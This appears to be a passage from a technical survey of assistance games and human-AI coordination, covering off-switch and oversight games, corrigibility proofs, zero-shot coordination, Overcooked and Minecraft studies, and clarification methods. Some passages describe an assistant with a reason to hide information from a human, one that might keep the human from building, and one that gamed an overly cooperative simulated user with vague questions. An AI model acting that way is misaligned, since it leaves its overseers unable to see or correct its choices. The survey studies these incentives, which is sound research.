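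Later work adapts these models to longer interactions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states, and in each state an AI either acts or asks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game to prove that a small set of utility functions makes an assistant corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. The proof covers a single step first, then several.

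### When the human ignores the signal

Finding a team-optimal pair for the partially observable off-switch game is NP-complete, and people may not reason about why the assistant is waiting. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who draws no conclusion from it. The problem then becomes easy to solve, but more information for the human can lower the score. Suppose the human sees the row and the assistant sees the column, with all six cells equally likely:

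| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **Case 2** | 2 | −3 |
| **Case 3** | −4 | −4 |

A human who sees the exact case allows the action only in case 1, because the action averages −1/2 in case 2. The assistant then does best by waiting every time, and the pair averages 1/3 overall. If the human can tell only whether it is case 3, they allow the action in the other two cases, where it averages 1/4. The assistant then does best by waiting when it sees A and switching itself off when it sees B, which raises the overall average to 1/2. An assistant that controlled what this human saw would therefore have a reason to hide the difference between cases 1 and 2. If the human understood that the assistant waits only when it sees A, they could see the exact case and the pair could still average 1/2.

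*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how ignoring an assistant's signal can stop the assistant from sending it. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is damaged, which has a prior probability of 0.3. The operator knows how much they value speed and safety. For this operator, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, so without further information they expect a value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

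The robot can grab the item or ask the operator first, and asking lowers the score by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence of danger, they still expect 49 from the grab and let the robot go ahead. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, and it grabs the item even when it knows the shelf is damaged. Neither the robot nor the operator can improve the score by changing only their own policy, so the pair of policies is person-by-person optimal.

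If both understand that the robot asks only about damaged shelves, this operator will always stop it. The robot is unsure about the operator's priorities and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they would welcome the grab either way. Even so, this protocol raises the expected score by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

The operator may also learn over repeated rounds. Grabs from a damaged shelf topple the stack or drop the item 90 percent of the time, and grabs from a sound shelf never do, so the operator soon learns of the damage from these failures. Alternatively, the robot can ask a question that the operator will ignore this round but take into account from the next round on. Tong proves that always asking about a damaged shelf is better than never asking, provided the robot's probability that the operator would want to stop the grab is above 100/(840γ), or about 0.13 when γ = 0.9.

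## Reaching a good pair without agreeing on it first

The warehouse robot's question helps only if the operator knows it means a shelf is damaged, and computing the best pair of rules does not give the operator that knowledge. When several pairs are equally good, even two agents who have each computed all of them may choose rules from different pairs that don't work together.

### Six codes for three goals

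Suppose a person needs one of three documents, each equally likely, and has three buttons. Any code that gives each document its own button works perfectly, provided the assistant reads the buttons the same way. There are 3! = 6 such codes. With n goals and n signals there are n! codes, or 3,628,800 when n = 10.

Now suppose the person picks one of the six codes at random and the assistant separately does the same. Whichever code the person picks, the assistant's six possible choices compare with it as follows:

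| Buttons on which the codes agree | Number of assistant codes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 1/3 |
| None | 2 | 0 |

The average is (1 + 3 × 1/3 + 0)/6 = 1/3. An assistant that ignored the buttons and guessed would do equally well. The same holds for any n, because the two codes assign a given document the same button with probability 1/n. Both agents have a perfect rule, and information loss and computation loss are zero, but for n = 3 the coordination loss is 2/3.

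A planner who chooses both agents' actions doesn't have this problem. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as one such planner preserves the best value but loses information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick.

### Agreement, focal points and symmetry

The human and the assistant could agree on a code beforehand. In the three-button case, one sentence or a printed card would be enough. But they need a shared language to make the agreement, and every new pair has to make it again. It is also hard to agree on what to do in situations nobody has foreseen, such as those that self-driving cars from different firms encounter in traffic every day.

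People often coordinate without agreeing beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City should go to meet. Some places stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and Schelling called such options focal points. If each button carries the name of a document, the code in which each button stands for the document it names is a focal point among the six possible codes.

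Focal points depend on shared context. An assistant trained on human writing has much of this context, while an agent trained from scratch in a simulated game has none. The option that stands out may also be a poor one. In the file-format example, two people might both choose the old format because it is familiar, and score 0 instead of 10.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for strategies that work without prior agreement or meaningful labels. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner from the first game. In the main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents trained together will settle on one of the nine and score 1. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9 and average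 about 0.11. If both pick the one lever with a different value, they always score 0.9.

Other-play finds such strategies by training against relabelled partners. Let Φ be the set of all relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. The algorithm maximizes

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

where J is the ordinary value of the pair. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each agent in every game, so a strategy that relies on "lever 4" earns little.

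Other-play needs some asymmetry. If the three buttons are interchangeable, shuffling them removes all the information in a press, and no strategy averages more than 1/3. But if the buttons take different amounts of effort and some documents are needed more often than others, the best code assigns the easiest button to the document needed most often, the next easiest to the next most often needed, and so on. If both sides know the efforts and the frequencies, each can work out this code alone.

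Hu and colleagues argued that if every designer trains agents separately and without shared labels, no learning rule does better than other-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in the proof, which assumes that other-play has only one best solution. In their counterexample, the players choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 in a round if their choices match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second.

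In the first round, the players can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan averages 1/2 when both players follow it, and the two plans score equally under other-play. But when a player who repeats meets a player who switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the average is −1/2. If training produces both plans equally often, agents from separate runs average 0, the same as guessing in both rounds.

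Treutlein and colleagues repair the algorithm with a fixed rule that ranks the tied solutions. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest rank. They prove that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, and in their experiments agents from separate runs scored close to the optimum. But the ranking came from a randomly initialized neural network that every designer had to share. Sharing that network is another arbitrary convention agreed on in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They therefore conclude that the problem was badly posed. They suggest letting designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, and they concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

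People don't choose how to play by running other-play, so whether it works well with them has to be tested. Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give limited hints about colour and rank. The maximum score is 25. Other-play shuffles the five colours, which discourages codes such as "a blue hint means play your first card". For each method, they trained twelve agents that differed in network design and random seed.

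| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card could be played or discarded, which encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Other-play alone still leaves a gap of more than eight points between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that incompatible tied solutions cause some of this gap.

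Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an agent trained by both methods and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with other machines was a poor predictor of its score with people. Even with the better agent, players lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best hand-written agents averaged 15 with people, about the same as the other-play agent, and pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

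### Partners trained on themselves

Self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In two-player games like these, where one side's gain is the other's loss, any best strategy for one player is still best against any best strategy for the other, and an opponent's mistake can only help. In a team, partners who follow strategies from different best pairs can do badly together, and one partner's mistake can hurt both.

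Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in an environment based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both see the whole kitchen and know the score, so any failure comes from habits and skill, not from private information. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They then compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained alongside this model.

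The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a second imitation model they had never been paired with. In one typical failure, the agent acted as if its partner, who was standing next to the plates, would make the optimal move and turn round to fetch an onion. The partner picked up a plate instead, and so did the agent. With real people, agents trained alongside the human model did better than self-play agents in most kitchens, though the difference was smaller than in simulation.

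Strouse, McKee and colleagues later trained an agent without recordings of people (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). They first trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to play with all the saved versions, a method called fictitious co-play. In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than both self-play agents and agents trained on human data, and people preferred it.

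When the agent trained with untrained and half-trained partners as well as fully trained ones, it and an imitation model of a person made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when it trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Much of the difficulty in these kitchens therefore comes from partners of unexpected skill, and agreeing on a code would not remove that difficulty.

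People also don't share a single convention that an assistant could learn. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people and found that the people followed several different conventions in the same kitchen.

The person in these tests has no private goal, so the tests leave out what makes assistance hard. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added such a goal. Its kitchen could serve tomato soup as well as onion soup, and the person disliked onions and fetched only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play still put onions into the tomato soups, which made them worthless. Training with many partners had prepared it only for different ways of reaching a known goal.

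In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues counted over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of which test new partners in a familiar kitchen. They found that self-play in many different kitchens is not enough to keep agents from forming private conventions, although a 2025 result had raised hopes that it would be. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. In one Overcooked kitchen, when separately trained agents stood in the same spot holding an onion, some moved left and others went for the pot.

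The paper's method trains several self-play agents across many kitchens, saves copies of them at early, middle and late stages of training, and uses all the copies as partners to train a new agent. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a test, 73 people played with agents from six methods in two kitchens. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, while agents from four of the other five methods had trained in them. It still scored significantly higher than the agents from all five, and people rated it the most adaptable.

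Coordination with people is still harder than coordination between machines. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games with several kinds of agent, and scores were generally lower than when the agents played with each other. The paper attributes this to differences in how well people knew the game.

People can also work out a shared strategy over repeated games, which a fixed agent cannot do. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from one Overcooked game to the next as they did this, while pairs of a person and an AI stayed at the same level.

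### Learning a code together

If a person and an assistant interact many times, they can start with mismatched codes and correct them. Suppose there are two goals and two buttons, and the person and the assistant start with opposite codes. Both learn of the mismatch from the first failure. If only one of them then switches codes, they succeed from then on, but they keep failing for as long as both switch after each failure.

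Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build a general method on this asymmetry. In each of T rounds, the human sees a goal θ_t and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, and both see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. They measure success by assistance regret:

R_T = α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(π_H,t, π_A,t; θ_t)

Both sums run over all T rounds. The first is the total reward of the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, and the second is the total reward the human and the assistant received with the rules they used in each round. The factor α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero, and in the long run the human and the assistant receive at least 63 percent of the reward the best fixed pair of rules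 would have produced.

The method works as follows:

1. The human runs a planning algorithm on all the goals so far. It returns a complete pair of rules, one for each agent.
2. The human follows the human half of this plan and ignores what the assistant is currently doing.
3. The assistant does not know the plan. It treats each human action as a separate learning problem and gradually favours the replies that have earned the most after that action, giving recent rounds enough weight to notice a change.

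Adding and subtracting the reward that the planned pair would have earned splits the regret into two parts. The first is the plan's shortfall against the best fixed pair. The second is the reward the human and assistant lose because the assistant has not yet learned its half of the plan. This second part is small if the plan rarely changes and the assistant adapts quickly after each change, properties that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call stability and adaptivity.

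The human's plan sometimes has to change because the best code depends on which goals come up most often, which nobody knows in advance. To avoid needless changes, the planner reuses the same random numbers each time it turns its softened solution into definite rules, so the rules change only if the softened solution does.

With the sizes of the action sets held fixed and logarithms left out, the planner's regret grows like √T, and so does the number of times it changes the plan. An assistant that has to follow p different plans over T rounds has a regret of about √(Tp). Putting √T in place of p gives

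√(T · √T) = T^(3/4)

This is the rate without prior agreement. The average shortfall per round falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

A small agreement beforehand improves the rate to T^(1/2), so halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. The human and assistant share a random string of actions and a table that maps sequences of human actions to rules for the assistant. Whenever the plan changes, the human performs the string as an alert, then performs the sequence for the assistant's new rule. The assistant looks up the rule and follows it without trial and error.

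With ten buttons, twenty documents and a million rounds, the alert takes 12 presses, and the chance that ordinary presses ever match it is at most one in a million. The assistant has 20¹⁰ possible rules, so naming one takes another 14 presses. Each change of plan therefore takes 26 rounds, during which the human's presses are unrelated to the documents the human needs.

No method can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a pair can reach this rate without the shared table.

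### When goals react to past play

These guarantees hold only if the sequence of goals is fixed before the first round. Suppose instead that an adversary picks each goal after seeing all earlier play. There are N equally valuable goals and N − 1 buttons, and the pair score 1 if the assistant identifies the goal.

The human and assistant may randomize, but in any one round they do so independently. A goal gets through more than half the time only if some button makes the assistant answer with that goal more than half the time. Each button can do this for at most one goal. There are N − 1 buttons, so at least one goal gets through at most half the time, and the adversary picks that goal.

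The pair therefore average at most 1/2. A fixed code chosen in hindsight to leave out the rarest goal would have averaged at least (N − 1)/N. The pair therefore fall short of the best pair's full value by at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round, or 1/6 for three goals and two buttons, however many rounds they play. With five or more goals, they also cannot reach the 63 percent target, since 63 percent of 4/5 is already slightly above 1/2.

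In practice, a person's goals depend partly on past play. For example, someone who receives the wrong document usually still needs the right one. This dependence violates the assumption behind the guarantees, but it is much milder than that of an adversary who always asks for whatever the pair handle worst. Neither result establishes how well the pair would do in ordinary cases like this.

### What the scheme asks of a person

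The human in this scheme runs an optimization algorithm. They keep a record of every goal so far, compute a plan for both agents, and stick to their half of it even while the assistant keeps making mistakes. People form stable habits, but they tend to change their approach after a failure, which makes their behavior harder for the assistant to learn.

Part of the guarantee still holds without the planner. The assistant's algorithm needs only a list of its possible actions and the rewards it receives, and it learns good replies to any person whose habits change slowly. But it cannot improve those habits, so any further gain comes from the human's planning. With a person who always presses left, for example, the assistant can at best learn which single document to fetch.

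The number of rounds needed is another obstacle. For three buttons and three documents, leaving out logarithms and unstated constants, the formula for the slower rate gives an average shortfall of 0.1 after about 70 million rounds. The formula for the faster rate gives that shortfall after about 32,000 rounds, or nearly two years at 50 requests a day. These are worst-case bounds, and easy cases take far less time. If the person keeps to one of the six perfect codes, the assistant can rule out one document for a button after each mistake, so it makes at most two mistakes per button, or six in all.

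Even in this simple case, the assistant must see the reward to learn the person's code. If the three documents are equally likely, all six codes produce the same pattern of button presses, so the assistant could never learn from the presses alone which code the person uses. In the original assistance game, the assistant does not see the reward. A person could provide this feedback by marking each result right or wrong, which is easy for a document but much harder for work they cannot readily check.

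## What follows for the design of assistance games

A designer who can program only the assistant has three options, each of which reduces one loss but allows another. The designer can have the assistant plan around the person's existing habits, have it interpret the person's actions as deliberate hints, or change what the person and the assistant know about each other.

### Planning around a fixed human

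The most direct approach is to choose a model of the human, hold it fixed and compute the assistant's best response. The human becomes part of the environment, leaving a single-agent POMDP. The designer no longer has to search over human rules, but gives up every improvement that would require the person to behave differently. In the office-supplies game, the best response to a person who never signals is worth 69, and no further planning by the assistant can raise this to 69.272.

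The remaining POMDP can still be very hard. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the human sees the plan. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The players score 1 for each correct block they place or remove and −1 for each incorrect one. There are over 20,000 actions, though only a few are usually possible at any moment. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, each a possible goal, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

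The number of houses is less of an obstacle than it seems. Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses takes log₂ 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1,330 bits, or about 166 characters of plain text. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps, so less than one bit per step would be enough. But the human and the assistant share no code that assigns a short message to each house, and the human's task is to build, so the assistant has to infer the plan from ordinary building.

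Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. With a fixed simulated human, the assistant contributed nothing to the house. They think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on what the human did. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, with an extra training term for correct placement, raised its share of the house to 7 percent. But with that reward, the task is no longer an assistance game, and they warn that such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

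Their own algorithm separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. From the history so far, the network produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- the probability of each action the human might take next;
- a first guess at which assistant actions are worth trying;
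- an estimate of the reward still to come.

The search uses the first output to score each simulated move and the second to simulate the human. The network then trains on the search's choices and the actual outcomes. On houses it had not trained on, the assistant built 27 percent of the structure. The simulated human placed or removed 158 blocks instead of 200, and the share of the house they finished rose from 71 to 80 percent.

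### Which human to plan for

The result depends on the quality of the human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained to maximize reward, three imitated 18 recorded episodes by five people, and three, called piKL models, combined this imitation with a search for reward. The table shows one imitation model and one piKL model. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the moves of people playing alone, so lower is better.

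| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people do and predicted people's moves badly. The imitation models predicted individual moves well, but their small errors accumulated and the models built too slowly. In tests with all eight human models, the assistants trained with reward-only models did worst and those trained with piKL models did best.

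The best of these assistants, which used planning, cut the number of actions a piKL human needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper cut it only to 241. Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human, in varying order. On average, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the planning assistant 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the planning assistant than alone. The planning assistant also learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

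This is good evidence that a best response to a careful model of the human can help real people, but the task favours this approach because the person has an exact plan and every block is either right or wrong.

### Simulated users who talk

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the formal model to goals that change during a conversation and that nobody listed in advance.

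The weak point is again the model of the human. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users. One simulator was a general-purpose model told to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on users' messages in real chatbot conversations. In a study, 283 people worked on writing tasks and chose between the replies of two assistants.

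The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58 percent against the original and 57 percent against the role-play-trained assistant. Training with the role-playing simulator had seemed successful because it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Using a larger model for role-playing brought no significant improvement, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

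*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant that learned a best response to the wrong human. The simulated user was so cooperative that any vague question, such as whether there was anything to add, prompted it to reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon learned to keep asking vague questions. The remedy was to train with a stricter simulator. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that overly cooperative simulators can also make an assistant look better in testing than it is.

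Inferring rewards from behaviour carries the same risk. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality does far more harm than the irrationality itself. In its example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. An assistant that assumes foresight concludes that the distant reward is not much larger. An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person has. If someone takes the stairs because the lift is broken, an assistant that thinks the lift works will infer that they like stairs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the worst case, such an error makes a robot update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

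### Reading actions as hints

An assistant that assumes people act as if they were alone ignores any attempt to teach it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac correct this with a short chain of models:

1. H0 is a literal human, who pursues the goal as if working alone.
2. R1 is a literal assistant, which interprets the human as H0.
3. H2 is a teaching human, who chooses actions with R1's response in mind.
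4. R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which interprets the human as H2.

One example is a building task in which one block already stands on another. The human adds a third block, and then the assistant adds a fourth. The human wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect one scores −1.

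Let b be the assistant's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants it always puts the block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so chooses the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, R1 therefore believes in the wide shape with probability

p = b / ( b + (1 − b)/2 ) = 2b / (1 + b)

R1's belief cannot exceed this value. The calculation already assumes that H0 never makes a mistake, so treating the human as more rational cannot raise the limit.

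R1 expects a score of 2p if it adds its block at the side and 2(1 − p) if it adds it on top, so it chooses the side only when p > 1/2. That requires 4b > 1 + b, or b > 1/3. If b < 1/3, R1 adds its block on top when the human has placed one at the side. When the human has placed one on top, R1 adds its block at the side, because only the tall shape has a block on top. Both cases produce the tall shape, so a human who wants the wide one cannot get it.

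H2 chooses between the two placements by predicting R1's response, and assumes that R1 sometimes errs. With b = 0.2, and with R1 choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(value), H2 expects these scores:

| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the wide shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **Wants the tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

H2 now places a block on the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. R3 knows this, so it can infer the goal from one block, and the pair always score 2. The argument depends on R1's errors, because without them the two placements would have the same value for each goal when b is below 1/3, and H2 would have no reason to prefer one.

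Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of best responses gives a team-optimal pair in games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions. First, no action is best for H2 under two different goals. Second, with the right reply, each signal still leads to as much reward as a planner who knew θ could get. The time to check these conditions and find the signals grows only in proportion to |Θ|·|A_H|·|A_A|.

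Many games fall outside this class. In the office-supplies game, making one of each gives up some reward. Other games have too few actions for the goals, such as two buttons for four documents, or some 20,000 moves for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Identical buttons fail even when there are enough of them, because R1 learns nothing from any press and so H2 has no preference between them. The method can amplify existing differences in how people would act alone, but it cannot create a code without them.

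In the block-building results, R1's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b) as the human becomes more rational, while R3's approaches certainty from every prior tested. These results come from simulated humans, and getting R3 close to certainty can require an implausibly careful human. A human who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 by choosing the top when b = 0.2, but only 0.017 when b = 0.01. If H2 also chooses with probability proportional to exp(β·value), then after seeing a block placed at the side, R3 considers the wide shape more likely only when β is above about 3 in the first case and about 270 in the second.

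### When the person does not teach

A designer rarely knows whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer, and proved a ranking that holds in every game with a shared payoff:

V(H2, R3) ≥ V(H2, R1) ≥ V(H0, R1) ≥ V(H0, R3)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. First, H2 does at least as well with R3 as with R1, because R3 is a best response to H2. Second, H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does. Third, H0 does at least as well with R1 as with R3, because R1 is a best response to H0. The last two steps together show that an assistant that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that looks for hints in the actions of someone who gives none.

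The block task gives the following averages when b = 0.2 and both assistants choose their best action without error:

| | Literal assistant, R1 | Pragmatic assistant, R3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human, H0** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Teaching human, H2** | 1.6 | 2 |

R3 does badly with the literal human because it mistakes half of the tall shapes for wide ones. For any b below 1/3, R3 has the higher average only if the share of people who teach exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold is 50 percent at b = 0.2 and 98 percent at b = 0.01.

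Milli and Dragan then tested both assumptions on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids. The tiles came in three colours, each either safe or dangerous, and a simulated robot had to infer from a person's path which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own path, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The literal robot was more accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference in that group was not statistically significant.

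Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model fit only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

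A model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals, as an example from Milli and Dragan shows. In nine observations, goal 1 occurs three times and goal 2 six times. One ambiguous action follows each goal a third of the time, and every other action identifies the goal. A model with exactly these frequencies treats the ambiguous action as uninformative. A second model wrongly makes that action twice as likely under goal 2 as under goal 1. It fits the actions worse, but it assigns the true goals a probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the accurate model. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second model, which would reverse the result.) The example depends on the robot's prior, which wrongly treats both goals as equally likely. The second model's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also reach 4/27.

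Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block task supports both sides. R1 has the higher average with a literal human, but it never builds the wide shape, so someone who wants that shape cannot learn a signal that would get it. With R3, someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can put the block on top next time. The ranking leaves out this advantage because it assumes that people's behavior stays fixed. How much the advantage is worth depends on whether people discover the signal, which the block-building calculations do not test.

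The risk extends beyond pragmatic assistants. In Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations, a human who neither taught nor chose rationally got the right recipe only about 40 percent of the time.

### Changing what the two know

The other option is to change the information structure. In the block task, the assistant could ask which shape the person wants. After a block at the side with b = 0.2, R1's belief in the wide shape is 1/3. It can act at once for an expected score of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, or ask first and score 2. Asking raises the expected score by 2/3, so the assistant should ask whenever the burden on the person is less than that. The limit on what the assistant can infer from actions no longer matters, and the person doesn't have to know how the assistant interprets blocks.

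An explicit question can reduce the information loss, because it adds a communication channel, and the coordination loss, because it uses a language both sides already know. But it takes the person's time.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this comparison to language models. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed user model and works as follows:

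1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, the method simulates the user's answers and updates the weights.
3. It estimates how much better the assistant's next action would be after each answer.
4. It asks the best question if the expected value of asking, minus the user's effort, is higher than that of acting now.

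In one test, an assistant using REVOIR planned household tasks like making an omelet for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When REVOIR also had examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

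In a second test, which used ambiguous factual questions, some users could correct a wrong answer. With these users, answering also brought in information, so REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. A version designed to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, whether or not this improved the answer, was about as accurate but asked more questions when users could not correct its answers. General-purpose reasoning models asked very few questions when they had more time to think.

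REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tried it with real users. Like any best response to a simulated person, it may work less well with real people, though the simulated users in its tests did differ from the model it planned with. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants that can also handle ambiguity by giving one reply that covers several interpretations, instead of asking a question.

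A shared log turns private information into common information. It can keep what the two established in earlier sessions, which an assistant without memory would lose, and it can show the person what the assistant has inferred. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat interface that lists the goals it has inferred from the conversation and explains how well each reply served them. Users can lock goals, mark them complete or add their own. This reduces coordination loss because the person can correct a misreading before it affects more replies. But a log helps only if the assistant uses it, and in OnGoal one language model infers the goals while another writes the replies, so the list may not match the goals the second model is acting on.

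The designer can also make the assistant's policy easy for the human to know. In the block task, both shapes need another block at the side, and a fully convinced R3 adds one there whatever the human did. An assistant that always adds a block at the side would do just as well without inferring anything. A person who knew this rule would add the missing block and always score 2. This removes the coordination loss without a model of the human. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that simpler robots may be better if people can teach them more easily.

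A simple rule usually achieves less than a more flexible assistant could, because few tasks have a single reply that suits every goal. With four documents and two buttons, an assistant that announces which document each button brings guarantees the best possible average of 1/2, but nobody could remember such a list for thousands of possible requests.

| Design | Loss it reduces | What the designer accepts |
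|---|---|---|
| Best response to a fixed human model | Computation loss | The person's habits stay as they are, and errors in the model add to the coordination loss |
| Reading actions as hints | Coordination loss, if the person teaches | A larger coordination loss if the person does not |
| Explicit questions | Information and coordination loss | The person's time, and a model of how people answer |
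| Shared log | Coordination loss, and information loss if it reveals something new | Upkeep, and the risk that the log and the assistant's behaviour differ |
| A policy the person can know | Coordination loss | A less flexible assistant |

An assistant could combine these designs by planning with a model learned from real users, asking questions when the answers are worth the interruption, and keeping a log that the user can correct. Letting the assistant send messages to the user would also remove one reason for it to hide options, as in the CUDA example.

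### What a designer may claim

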